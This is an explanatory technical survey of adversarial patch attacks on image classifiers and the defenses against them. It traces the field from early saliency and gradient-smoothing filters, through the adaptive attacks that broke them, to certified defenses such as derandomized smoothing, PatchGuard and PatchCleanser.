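# Defenses against adversarial patches: from gradient smoothing to PatchCleanser and after

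## Adversarial patches and the first defenses, 2017 to 2020: filtering the image

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets to make an image classifier, a neural network that labels pictures, give a wrong label. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker and place it in front of a camera, or paste it into a digital file. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For example, a classifier may output "toaster" for a picture in which a person would still see a banana next to a garish sticker.

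The first defenses appeared in 2018, within months of the first attacks. They were filters that tried to locate the patch and erase it before the image reached the classifier. After two well-regarded filters failed against attacks designed to defeat them, researchers also began building defenses in 2020 with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's label for a given image.

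### How a patch attack works

Attacks on image classifiers are older than adversarial patches. The usual kind changes every pixel of an image slightly. The attacker looks for an altered image that makes a chosen wrong label as probable as possible, without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower a label's score, and repeatedly adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises the chosen label's score. If ε is small enough, people cannot see the difference.

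Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, limited the area an attacker may alter instead of how much each pixel may change. Their patch is universal, meaning that the same patch works on many images. They train it by pasting it into random images at random locations, rotations and scales, and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent to make the target label more probable. Formally, they seek the patch p that maximizes the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)), where ŷ is the target label and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after transformation t. Because the average covers many backgrounds, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch was placed beside the banana as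 a printed sticker.

Such a patch has to be fairly large, covering about 10% of the image to succeed in roughly 90% of cases. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reduced this to 2%, using a 42×42-pixel square on a 299×299 image without covering the main object. Each step of the attack pushes the image toward the target label and away from whichever label currently scores highest. A patch made for one image and one position is strong but brittle, and moving it by a single pixel restores the original label. Training over many images and positions, as Brown and colleagues did, removes the brittleness but makes the patch somewhat weaker. With pixel values kept within the normal range, these transferable patches made the target the top label in 74.1% of trials and produced some wrong label in 78.9%.

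The two papers disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argued that a classifier must give each image one label and so picks out the most salient item, and that a patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by changing pixels anywhere in attacked images until the classifier returned the right label. Much of the necessary change fell outside the patch, and in some images nearly all of it did. If Karmon and colleagues are right, a defense that searches for the most influential region will sometimes select an area outside the patch.

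### Two measures of robustness

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) defined the threat precisely. The attacker knows the classifier, places a square of fixed size at one of a set of allowed locations, and can change the pixels inside it to any valid values. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. Since the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged, this threat model also covers every smaller shape that fits inside the square.

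Robust accuracy is then the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under the worst allowed patch. Trying every patch is infeasible, because a 42×42 color patch has 5,292 values, each with 256 levels. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy instead. Running an attack and counting the images that still get the right label gives the empirical robust accuracy, which is an upper bound because a better attack might fool the classifier on more of them. Counting only the images that provably keep the right label under every allowed patch gives the certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound because some images may be safe even though the proof fails.

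How informative an upper bound is depends on the attack used to obtain it. The relevant test is a white-box adaptive attack, which the attacker optimizes with full knowledge of both the classifier and the defense. The first filters looked effective mainly because their designers tested them against patches made for the undefended classifier.

### Digital Watermarking

Hayes (2018) introduced the first of these filters in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*. Hayes treats the patch as if it were a watermark stamped on the image, and borrows from the literature on removing watermarks.

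The method begins with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly it influences the classifier's predicted label. Hayes computes the map by guided backpropagation, which traces the output for that label back through the network to the pixels, discarding negative signals. The influential pixels in a natural photograph tend to be scattered, but a patch has to outweigh the rest of the image from a small area, so its influential pixels should form a dense clump.

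To isolate that clump, Hayes marks every pixel whose saliency exceeds a threshold, then closes small holes using erosion and dilation, two standard operations that slightly shrink and grow regions. The filter discards marked regions whose area is below a second threshold. The remaining regions form a mask, the filter sets the pixels under it to zero, and the classifier labels the masked image.

Hayes's filter was tested on 400 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG-19. It recovered the correct label in 98% of successful attacks that used a patch covering 2% of the image and aimed for a specific wrong label with 90% confidence. It recovered only 63% when the attack stopped as soon as the classifier gave any wrong label. Hayes attributes the difference to barely successful patches leaving a weaker trace in the saliency map. The filter also reduced VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2%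 to 65.4%.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) reran the filter in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, using the classifier Inception v3 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and found greater damage. Clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy under attack with a 42×42 patch was 67.7%, so the defended classifier did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

A classifier using this filter can be less accurate on clean images than on attacked ones because the filter blacks out whatever the saliency map highlights. When a patch is present, the map usually highlights the patch, and since these patches sat near the border, blacking one out has little effect on the classifier. When there is no patch, the map highlights the object itself, so the filter removes what the classifier needs. Chiang and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images, where accuracy was 45.3%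 on clean images and 59.3% under attack. As they tuned the filter to do better on attacked images, it did worse on clean ones.

A result like this also shows that the attack was weak. An attacker who can set the patch pixels to any values can leave them unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The 67.7% therefore overstates the filter's robustness by at least 15 points, and a better patch might reveal a larger error.

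Hayes considered an attacker who knows about the defense but not its exact thresholds. Hayes argued that running the standard attack through the filter fails because the filter masks the patch as soon as it becomes influential, which leaves the attacker with no information about how to improve it. The attacker can instead scatter the altered pixels so that they don't form a dense clump. The filter recovered 91.2% of labels when 2% of pixels were altered inside a square covering 5% of the image. Recovery fell to 29.9% when the same number of pixels was spread over a quarter of the image, and to 4.6% when they were spread over the whole image. Hayes concluded that the defense holds as long as the attacker has to stay within a small area, as in the patch setting.

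### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer and colleagues built a filter that works on the image's pixels without using the classifier. Adversarial patches tend to look like noise, with sharp changes in color from one pixel to the next, while most of a natural image is smoother. The filter measures these changes and darkens the areas where they are dense.

For each pixel they take the difference from its neighbor in the horizontal and in the vertical direction, square both, add them and take the root. This is the image gradient, which has nothing to do with the gradient of the network's output that Hayes uses. They rescale the result across the image so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and call it g(x). Then they cut the map of g into overlapping windows of 15×15 pixels. If the average of g in a window is 0.1 or less, they set g to zero throughout that window, which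 leaves smooth parts of the picture alone. Finally they multiply each pixel by a factor that depends on what remains of g:

T(x) = x · (1 − λg(x))

Here λ sets the strength of the smoothing, and the product λg is capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

On Inception v3, a 42×42 patch reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. With the filter at λ = 2.3, accuracy was 70.9% under attack and 71.1% on clean images. Under a 60×60 patch, which covers about 4% of the image, accuracy was 0.8% without the filter and 69.4% with it. A weaker filter, with λ = 1.5, kept clean accuracy at 72.7%, but accuracy under the larger patch fell to 55.7%. JPEG compression, a popular defense against faint changes to an image, gave 45.0% accuracy under the 42×42 patch at a similar clean accuracy.

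Naseer and colleagues also ran a test that should have caught a fragile filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown earlier in 2018 that many defenses against faint changes work only because they contain steps, such as rounding or thresholding, that give the attacker's optimizer no usable gradient. To attack such defenses, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker sends the image through the filter and the network as usual, but computes the gradient as if the filter were a simpler function, most often the identity, which returns the image unchanged.

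On 1,000 ImageNet images with 42×42 patches, this attack succeeded 88% of the time against the undefended classifier, 75% against a median filter, 73% against JPEG compression, 25.6% against Digital Watermarking, and 18% against Local Gradients Smoothing. Naseer and colleagues took the 18% rate as evidence that Local Gradients Smoothing is a strong defense, because it suppresses the noise in the patch almost to zero and so leaves the attacker few options.

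The same number could also reflect a poor gradient approximation in the attack. Replacing a filter by the identity is a fair approximation when the filter barely changes the image, as Naseer and colleagues noted when they introduced the technique. This holds for JPEG compression. It also holds for Local Gradients Smoothing over most of the image, but inside a noisy patch the filter multiplies pixels by values close to zero. When the attacker follows the approximate gradient and brightens a pixel there, the network still receives a nearly black one.

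The approximation also keeps the attack from finding the most useful change, which is to make neighboring pixels in the patch resemble each other. Such a patch has a low g, so the filter lets it through, but the attack could discover this only from the derivative of g, which the identity approximation discards. The 18% therefore measured how badly this attack fits this filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) documents the same mismatch outside the patch setting, where the identity approximation works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which stay close to the original image, but poorly against filters that redraw the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

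### The 2020 break

Chiang and colleagues first approximately reproduced the published results, using patches optimized without regard to the filters. They used the original classifiers, Inception v3 for Local Gradients Smoothing and VGG-19 for Digital Watermarking. They then repeated the attack, this time accounting for the filter.

For Local Gradients Smoothing, they differentiated through the smoothing formula itself instead of using the identity approximation. The windows and the threshold have no useful gradient, but the multiplication by 1 − λg does, and that was enough. For Digital Watermarking, they approximated the filter's backward pass with the identity. This gets around the obstacle Hayes had described, because the network still has a gradient at the pixels the filter has blacked out, and the attacker applies it to the patch as though the mask were not there.

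The table gives the accuracy that each defended classifier kept on ImageNet, as Chiang and colleagues measured it.

| Defense | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

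These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, a restriction that favors the defender. On smaller images, where Chiang and colleagues allowed patches anywhere, Local Gradients Smoothing gave no protection. With 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.5% with the filter and 0.4% without it. With a 2×2 patch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 60.7% with the filter and 80.1% without it. Digital Watermarking kept 15.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. Chiang and colleagues had to set the parameters of both filters by trial and error on these datasets, so the small-image results are weaker evidence of the filters' best performance than the ImageNet results are.

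Backward-pass approximation broke Digital Watermarking here, although it had done so poorly in the earlier test. The difference is probably partly due to the attacks' goals. Naseer and colleagues aimed every attack at one fixed target label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, which is much easier to achieve. Neither paper isolates the cause. Chiang and colleagues gave up on filters and proposed the first patch defense with a proof of robustness.

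### Newer filters under newer attacks

Other researchers kept building filters, with better ways to find the patch and repair the hole left by removing it. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) start from a saliency map, as Hayes did, but test the suspicious region before removing it. They paste the region into an unimportant corner of a different image. If the second image then gets the same label as the first, the region is probably an adversarial patch, since an ordinary piece of a photograph would not change the second image's label. A generative network then fills the hole with plausible content. The test partly solves the old problem of erasing the object from clean images.

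Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested this defense and five others with patches that are hard to see. They placed each patch where the texture hides changes well, started from the original pixels, and penalized changes that the eye would notice. The patches covered 14% of the image, but observers who compared attacked images with clean ones picked out the attacked image only 4.2% of the time. On ImageNet, the patches made a ResNet-50 classifier output "toaster" in 99.8% of cases against *Jujutsu*, 89.8% against Digital Watermarking, and 78.6% against Jedi. Jedi, a filter that looks for regions of unusually high entropy, was the most resistant of the six. The older patch of Brown and colleagues had a 0% success rate against *Jujutsu*.

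Dutta and Zhang made these patches on the undefended classifier, so the attack was not adaptive and did not require knowing which filter was in place. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Jujutsu*, which Chen and colleagues designed for universal patches. A patch tailored to one photograph may lose its effect when the check moves it to another, and the check then classifies it as harmless. Still, the filters failed against a kind of patch that their designers had not had in mind.

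The broadest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from object detectors, networks that both locate and name the things in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine filters on pedestrian detection. Local Gradients Smoothing still ranked fourth against ordinary patches, seven years after its publication. An attacker who added a smoothness term to the patch's training objective defeated it easily, as expected from the formula for g. Adaptive attacks also defeated several newer filters that use a separate network to detect the patch.

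PAD, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi held up better. PAD relies on a large segmentation model, and DIFFender on a diffusion model whose output varies at random. Zheng and colleagues attribute both defenses' resistance to the difficulty of getting good gradients through them. Local Gradients Smoothing looked strong in 2018 for the same reason, and a more persistent attacker may still defeat PAD and DIFFender. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. The case for Zmask and Jedi is better. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for high entropy. A patch seems to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them weakens the patch as well.

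*SpaNN* (2025), a patch detector, shows that trade-off in its own adaptive test. As the attacker puts more weight on hiding the patch, the patch loses its ability to fool the object detector faster than *SpaNN* loses its ability to spot the patch. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model, also withstood its designers' adaptive attacks, although it found fewer of the adversarial regions as the attacks put more weight on evasion. In both cases the designers chose the attacks on their own defense, as Naseer and colleagues had, so the scores remain upper bounds on robustness until someone with a reason to break these filters has tried.

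## The first guarantees, 2020 to 2021: interval bounds and votes over small regions

After breaking the early filters, Chiang and colleagues proposed a defense that computes, for a given image, limits on how far any allowed patch can move the classifier's scores. If the correct label still has the highest score at those limits, no allowed patch can change the prediction.

Within months, other researchers found simpler proofs that gave better results. Their classifiers label many small regions of the image separately and then combine the labels, so a small patch can affect only a few labels.

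### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation tracks a range of possible values for every number in a network. Suppose first that the patch's location is known. A pixel under the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, so its interval is [0, 1]. Every other pixel keeps its actual value, which is an interval of zero width. The method then computes each layer's intervals from those of the layer before it.

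In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b. If the inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output lies between these two values, where |W| means the weights without their signs:

Wμ + b − |W|r  and  Wμ + b + |W|r

For example, a neuron might have weights (2, −1) and no constant term. Its first input is a pixel under the patch, with interval [0, 1], and its second is a known 0.5. The midpoint of the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the half-width is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the output lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. Most networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two values, applying it to both ends gives the next interval, [0, 1.5].

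After the last layer, every class has an interval of possible scores. If the lower end for the correct class is above the upper end for every other class, no patch at that location can change the label. The attacker also chooses the location, so the check has to succeed at every possible one. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, there are (32 − 5 + 1)² = 784 locations to check.

The intervals are valid but loose, because the method treats the neurons in a layer as if each could reach its extreme value independently. If two neurons copy the same unknown pixel, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The excess width grows from layer to layer, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. The check can therefore fail on an image even when no patch could change its classification.

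Chiang and colleagues deal with this by training the network to have narrow intervals. Their training loss uses the worst-case margin between the correct class and each rival in place of the usual scores. This training is unstable, so they start with intervals of zero width and widen them gradually. They also fold the subtraction of one class's score from another's into the last layer and bound the difference directly, which removes some of the slack from treating the two scores as independent.

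Passing 784 sets of intervals through the network for every training image takes a lot of computation. Random patch training reduces this by using only a few random locations. In guided patch training, a second network predicts the margin at every location, and training uses one location per class that is predicted to be dangerous. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, training small networks on all locations took 45.8 GPU-hours on average and certified 22.0% of test images. Ten random locations gave 18.6% in 0.8 hours, and ten guided ones gave 18.8% in 3.7 hours.

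The shortcuts made it possible to train a larger network, which certified 30.3% of test images after 15.4 hours of training. Training on all locations would have taken almost 15 days. The shortcuts do not weaken the guarantee, because the final check still covers all 784 locations.

The larger network's clean accuracy was only 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same architecture without the defense. Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The method transfers well to other patch shapes. The network trained on 5×5 squares still certified 29.0% of images against straight lines of 25 pixels.

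Patch defenses soon moved from interval bounds to a different kind of proof, but interval bounds are still widely used for certified training in general. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes them as the method of choice, despite their looseness, because they are easy to optimize.

### Derandomized smoothing

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, nearly doubled the certified share with a proof that only requires counting. Their base classifier receives a vertical band of the image, s pixels wide. A special null value replaces (ablates) every pixel outside the band. The band can start at any column and wraps around the edge, so an image 32 pixels wide gives 32 ablated copies. The classifier labels each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

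A patch can influence a vote only if it overlaps the band behind that vote. Say the patch is m pixels wide and its left edge is at column i. A band overlaps it if the band starts anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1, which is m + s − 1 positions. In the worst case, every one of those votes was for the correct label and the attacker moves it to the same rival. Each such vote lowers the correct label's count by one and raises the rival's by one, so the lead shrinks by two. The label is therefore safe if its lead over every rival is at least

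2(m + s − 1)

with one more vote needed if ties go to the rival.

For a CIFAR-10 image with a 5×5 patch and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so the lead has to be at least 16 votes. If the vote is 25 to 7, the worst attack leaves it at 17 to 15, and the image is certified. If the vote is 22 to 10, an attacker might turn it into 14 to 18, so the image is not certified. The image may still be safe, because a patch would have to move at least six votes from the correct label to the rival just to force a tie, and some of the eight bands it touches may have voted for the rival already.

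With these settings, the method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 83.8% clean accuracy. Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours. The method also produced the first patch certificates on ImageNet, though only for 13.9% of images.

The title refers to randomized smoothing, an older family of defenses that classify many randomly altered copies of an image. Levine and Feizi had earlier built such a defense against attackers who change scattered pixels. On MNIST it kept 45 of 784 pixels in each copy, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. That is too many to check, so the defender samples some of them, estimates each class's share of the votes and leaves a margin for error. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

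With 32 bands, the defender can count every vote in 32 passes through the network instead of 10,000 to 100,000, and the certificate is exact. The exact count also permits a weaker condition for certification, because the defender knows how many votes each rival label has. Sampling methods often estimate only the leading label's share and assume that all other votes go to a single rival. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's column smoothing certified 57.4% of images with exact counting and 50.4% with sampling.

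They also tried square blocks instead of bands. An s×s block overlaps an m×m patch in (m + s − 1)² of its possible positions. On CIFAR-10, an 11×11 block shows about as many pixels as a 4-pixel band, and a 5×5 patch can affect 22% of the votes with blocks and 25% with bands. Bands still certified slightly more images.

Column smoothing is weak against wide, short patches, which tests with square patches do not reveal. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested it against non-square patches of 24 pixels. Certified accuracy fell close to zero for patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, and for patches 12 wide and 2 high. With 4-pixel bands, the 24-pixel-wide patch touches 27 of the 32 bands, so the formula requires a lead of 54 votes when there are only 32. The 12-pixel-wide patch requires a lead of 30. The 57.6% applies only to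 square patches, and an attacker has no reason to prefer those.

### PatchGuard

Classifying every band separately is slow. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) showed that a suitable network can produce all the regional answers in a single pass. A convolutional network already computes a grid of features, each depending on one part of the image, called its receptive field. It then averages these features to get a score for each class.

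In ordinary networks, the receptive fields are too large to limit how many features a patch can influence. Those of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, measure 483×483 pixels, more than a whole 224×224 image. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with patches covering 3% of the image and looked at the label each feature would give by itself. The attack raised the share of these labels that were wrong only from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the final label was wrong for 99.9% of images. The patch produced a few extremely large feature values, which dominated the average.

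PatchGuard therefore limits how many features a patch can reach and the effect of large values. To limit the number of features, Xiang and colleagues used BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). BagNet replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not mix neighboring positions. In PatchGuard's default version, each feature depends on a 17×17-pixel region of the image.

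If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighboring receptive fields are s pixels apart, the patch can reach a square window of features with side

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The count is the same as for bands, except that only every s-th position has a feature. For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarge the images to 192×192, so a 5×5 patch becomes 30×30. BagNet's receptive fields are 8 pixels apart, and (30 + 17 − 1)/8 rounds up to 6. The patch can thus reach at most 36 of the 484 features.

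PatchGuard uses robust masking to limit the effect of large feature values. Each feature contributes evidence for or against each class, and the defense sets negative evidence to zero. For each class, it then removes the window with the most evidence and adds up the rest. It predicts the class with the largest sum.

The proof considers each window that the patch might occupy. A rival class has evidence t outside that window, which the attacker cannot change, and evidence e inside it, which the attacker controls. The defense removes the strongest window anywhere in the grid. The attacker's window is one of the candidates, so the removed window holds at least e. The rival's final sum is therefore at most t + e − e = t, however large the attacker makes the values.

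The worst attack on the correct class erases all of that class's evidence in the attacker's window. The defense then removes the strongest window among the remaining features. The evidence left after both removals is the lower bound for the correct class. The defense certifies the image if this bound is above every rival's t for every possible window.

This proof uses the fact that the corrupted features are next to each other, which a plain vote count ignores. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven regions in a row, where C marks a vote for the correct label and W a vote for a wrong one:

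C C W C C W C C W C C

The attacker controls three consecutive regions. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, less than 2 × 3 = 6, so vote counting cannot certify the image. But the correct label still wins 6 to 5, because any three consecutive regions include one W and the attacker can flip only two correct votes. Robust masking certifies this image because the rival has at most 2 votes outside the attacker's window, while the correct label has at least 4 after both removals.

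On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, PatchGuard with BagNet certified 47.3% of images, compared with 9.3% for Clipped BagNet, an earlier defense that only limits the size of each feature's value. Masking accounts for only part of the difference, because PatchGuard also trains the network with the strongest window for the correct class masked out. Without this training, it certified 31.7%.

Xiang and colleagues also applied robust masking to Levine and Feizi's bands, where it certified 57.7%. This was little better than the original vote, which certified 56.2% when Xiang and colleagues ran it and 57.6% as Levine and Feizi reported it. The advantage of the BagNet version is speed. On high-resolution photographs it took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 404.4 for the version with bands and 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50.

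Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert trains a network with small receptive fields directly on a vote-counting condition. It checked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds and certified 60% of them.

| Defense, CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing, bands | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 83.9% | 47.3% |
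| PatchGuard, bands | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 86% | 60% |

### The cost of small regions

All the defenses in the table except interval bound propagation rely on a classifier that can label an image from small pieces of it. A 17×17 square covers about 0.6% of a 224×224 photograph, and many such squares contain only sky or fur. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 97.0% and BagNet 85.4%. Robust masking lowers BagNet's accuracy only to 83.9%, so most of the loss comes from the small receptive fields. On ImageNet, without a defense, ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% and BagNet 56.5%.

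Larger receptive fields raise clean accuracy but let the patch affect more features. In tests by Xiang and colleagues with 8×8 patches on CIFAR-10, enlarging the receptive fields from 9×9 to 33×33 raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 87.9% but lowered certified robust accuracy from 37.5% to 20.6%.

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues argued that this drawback comes largely from the type of network. They kept Levine and Feizi's bands, vote and proof, but replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into small tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from all tokens at every layer. A convolutional network combines information only from neighboring positions, so it has to process large areas of blank pixels. A transformer can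 leave out the tokens for blank tiles, which also saves computation.

On ImageNet with 32×32 patches and bands 19 pixels wide, their largest model, ViT-B, had a clean accuracy of 69.3% and certified 38.3% of images. A ResNet-50 used in its place had a clean accuracy of 51.5% and certified 18.3%. ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but ViT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50, still had a clean accuracy of 63.5% and certified 31.6%.

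But the choice of band width exaggerates the gap. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet-50 with 37-pixel bands, it certified 27% of images, about 6 points less than the transformer of similar size. Widening ViT-B's bands to 37 pixels at test time raised its clean accuracy to 73.2% and left the certified share almost unchanged, at 38.2%. That clean accuracy is still more than 8 points below the 81.7% of an ordinary ViT-B.

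The transformer was also faster. The smoothed ViT-B took 31.5 seconds to process a batch of 1,024 images, compared with 149.5 for the smoothed ResNet-50 and 0.67 for an undefended ResNet-50. Using only every tenth band reduced the ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% clean accuracy and 36.9% of images certified. *MRCert* (2026) still uses a later variant of this smoothing as its state-of-the-art baseline.

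Salman and colleagues also criticized PatchGuard's guarantee as brittle, because the defender has to choose the mask size in advance and the proof fails completely if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. Their comparison therefore lists PatchGuard's certified robust accuracy against larger patches as 0%. This is a real weakness with BagNet, where one corrupted feature outside the mask can take any value and outweigh all the others. With bands, each vote carries a confidence between 0 and 1, so an extra corrupted band could add at most 1 to a rival class's total, and a modified proof could allow for that.

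Derandomized smoothing doesn't require the defender to choose a patch size in advance. The lead in the vote determines how large a patch each image can withstand, so the share of images certified falls gradually as patches grow. PatchGuard's defender can get some protection against larger patches than expected by choosing a larger mask than seems necessary. On CIFAR-10, a mask sized for 8×8 patches lowered the share of images certified against 5×5 patches from 47.3% to 41.7%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 83.3%.

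## PatchCleanser, 2021 to 2022: masking the image twice

The voting defenses of 2020 show the classifier only small pieces of an image, so they lose much of their clean accuracy. The opposite approach is to hide one piece and show the classifier the rest. If a blank square, called a mask, covers the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the label. Most photographs are still easy to recognize with one part missing.

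The defender does not know where the patch is, but can try masks all over the image so that at least one covers it. The defender must then decide which of the resulting labels to trust. The most common label is unreliable because most masks miss the patch, so the attacker can still control the label. Choosing the rarest label can cause errors on clean images, where an unusual label often means that the mask hid something important.

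Minority Reports, a defense from 2020, stopped at this point and raised an alarm when the labels disagreed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) added a second round of masks that can identify the right label.

### Minority Reports: detection without recovery

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) slides a gray square across the image one pixel at a time and records the classifier's label at each position. Against a 5×5 patch it uses a 7×7 square, which hides the patch completely at a 3×3 block of positions. A 28×28 MNIST digit produces a 22×22 grid of labels.

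The defense then examines every 3×3 block in the grid. A block votes for a label if all nine of its cells have that label, and otherwise it abstains. If all the votes are for one label, the defense outputs that label. If two labels receive votes, the defense raises an alarm and gives no label.

McCoyd and colleagues certify an image if every block votes for the correct label when there is no patch. A patch added later cannot affect the block whose nine squares all hide it, so that block still votes for the correct label. If any other block votes for a different label, the defense raises the alarm.

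The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on the average confidence in a block. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, a low threshold gave 78.8% clean accuracy and certified 77.6% of images, while a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and certified 43.8%. A false alarm on a clean image counts as an error in these results.

The notes in *PatchCleanser* (2021), the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's code for the later defense, describe a gap in this proof. If the patch sits in a corner of the image, only one position of the square hides it, because every other position either leaves the corner pixel visible or extends past the edge. No block of nine is then safe from the attacker. Letting the squares start two pixels outside the image repairs the proof, but the CIFAR-10 figures come from the unrepaired version and may be too high.

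Minority Reports offers certified detection, meaning that an attack on a certified image either fails to change the label or raises an alarm. The voting defenses offer certified recovery: they output the correct label despite the patch. Detection is a weaker guarantee because an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose and leave the system without an answer. A driverless car with no human to take over may have no safe way to respond.

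*PatchCensor* (2021) argues for detection because recovery can be impossible when the patch covers the part of the image that identifies the object. This argument supports Minority Reports less than it might seem to, since that defense's certificate also requires the classifier to find the correct label with that part hidden.

Published scores can also overstate how well detection defenses work. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, note that two later detection defenses for classifiers, PatchVeto and ViP, reported clean accuracy without counting false alarms as errors.

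### Double masking

Xiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a dog to which an attacker has added a patch. In the first round, PatchCleanser applies its masks one at a time and records the classifier's label for each. Most masks miss the patch, and the classifier outputs "cat". With one mask it outputs "dog", and with another "fox".

If all the labels had been the same, PatchCleanser would have output that label and stopped. This usually happens with a clean image, because the classifier can still recognize a dog with one part hidden.

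Since the labels differ, PatchCleanser tests each label other than the majority label, "cat". Xiang and colleagues call these other labels disagreers. To test a disagreer, PatchCleanser keeps the mask that produced it, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and accepts the disagreer only if the label never changes. The mask that gave "dog" covers the patch, so no adversarial pixels remain. The classifier therefore outputs "dog" with every second mask, and PatchCleanser returns that label.

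The mask that gave "fox" leaves the patch visible. When one of the second masks covers the patch, the label changes to "dog", so PatchCleanser discards "fox".

If no disagreer passes this test, PatchCleanser outputs the majority label, which is usually correct on a clean image. One mask might hide the dog's head and produce "fox", but the label will often change again when a second mask hides something else, in which case PatchCleanser rejects "fox".

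### Why two masks are enough for a proof

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that the masks form a covering set, so that every allowed patch lies wholly under at least one of them. The second, called two-mask correctness, is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set

Here F is the classifier, x the clean image and y its correct label. A mask is a grid with zeros where it hides the image and ones elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The two masks may be identical, so the condition also covers images with a single mask.

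Suppose the attacker now adds any allowed patch, and let m* be a mask that covers it. Once m* is in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under m*. PatchCleanser can produce an output in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong label:

- All first-round labels agree. The label under m* is y, so the shared label must be y.
- A disagreer passes the second round. If its label were wrong, adding m* as the second mask would remove the patch and leave the clean image under two masks. The classifier would output y, and the disagreer would fail. Only y can pass.
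- PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. If that label were wrong, y would be among the disagreers because of m*. With m* in place, every second mask gives y, so PatchCleanser would already have output y in the second round. The majority label must therefore be y.

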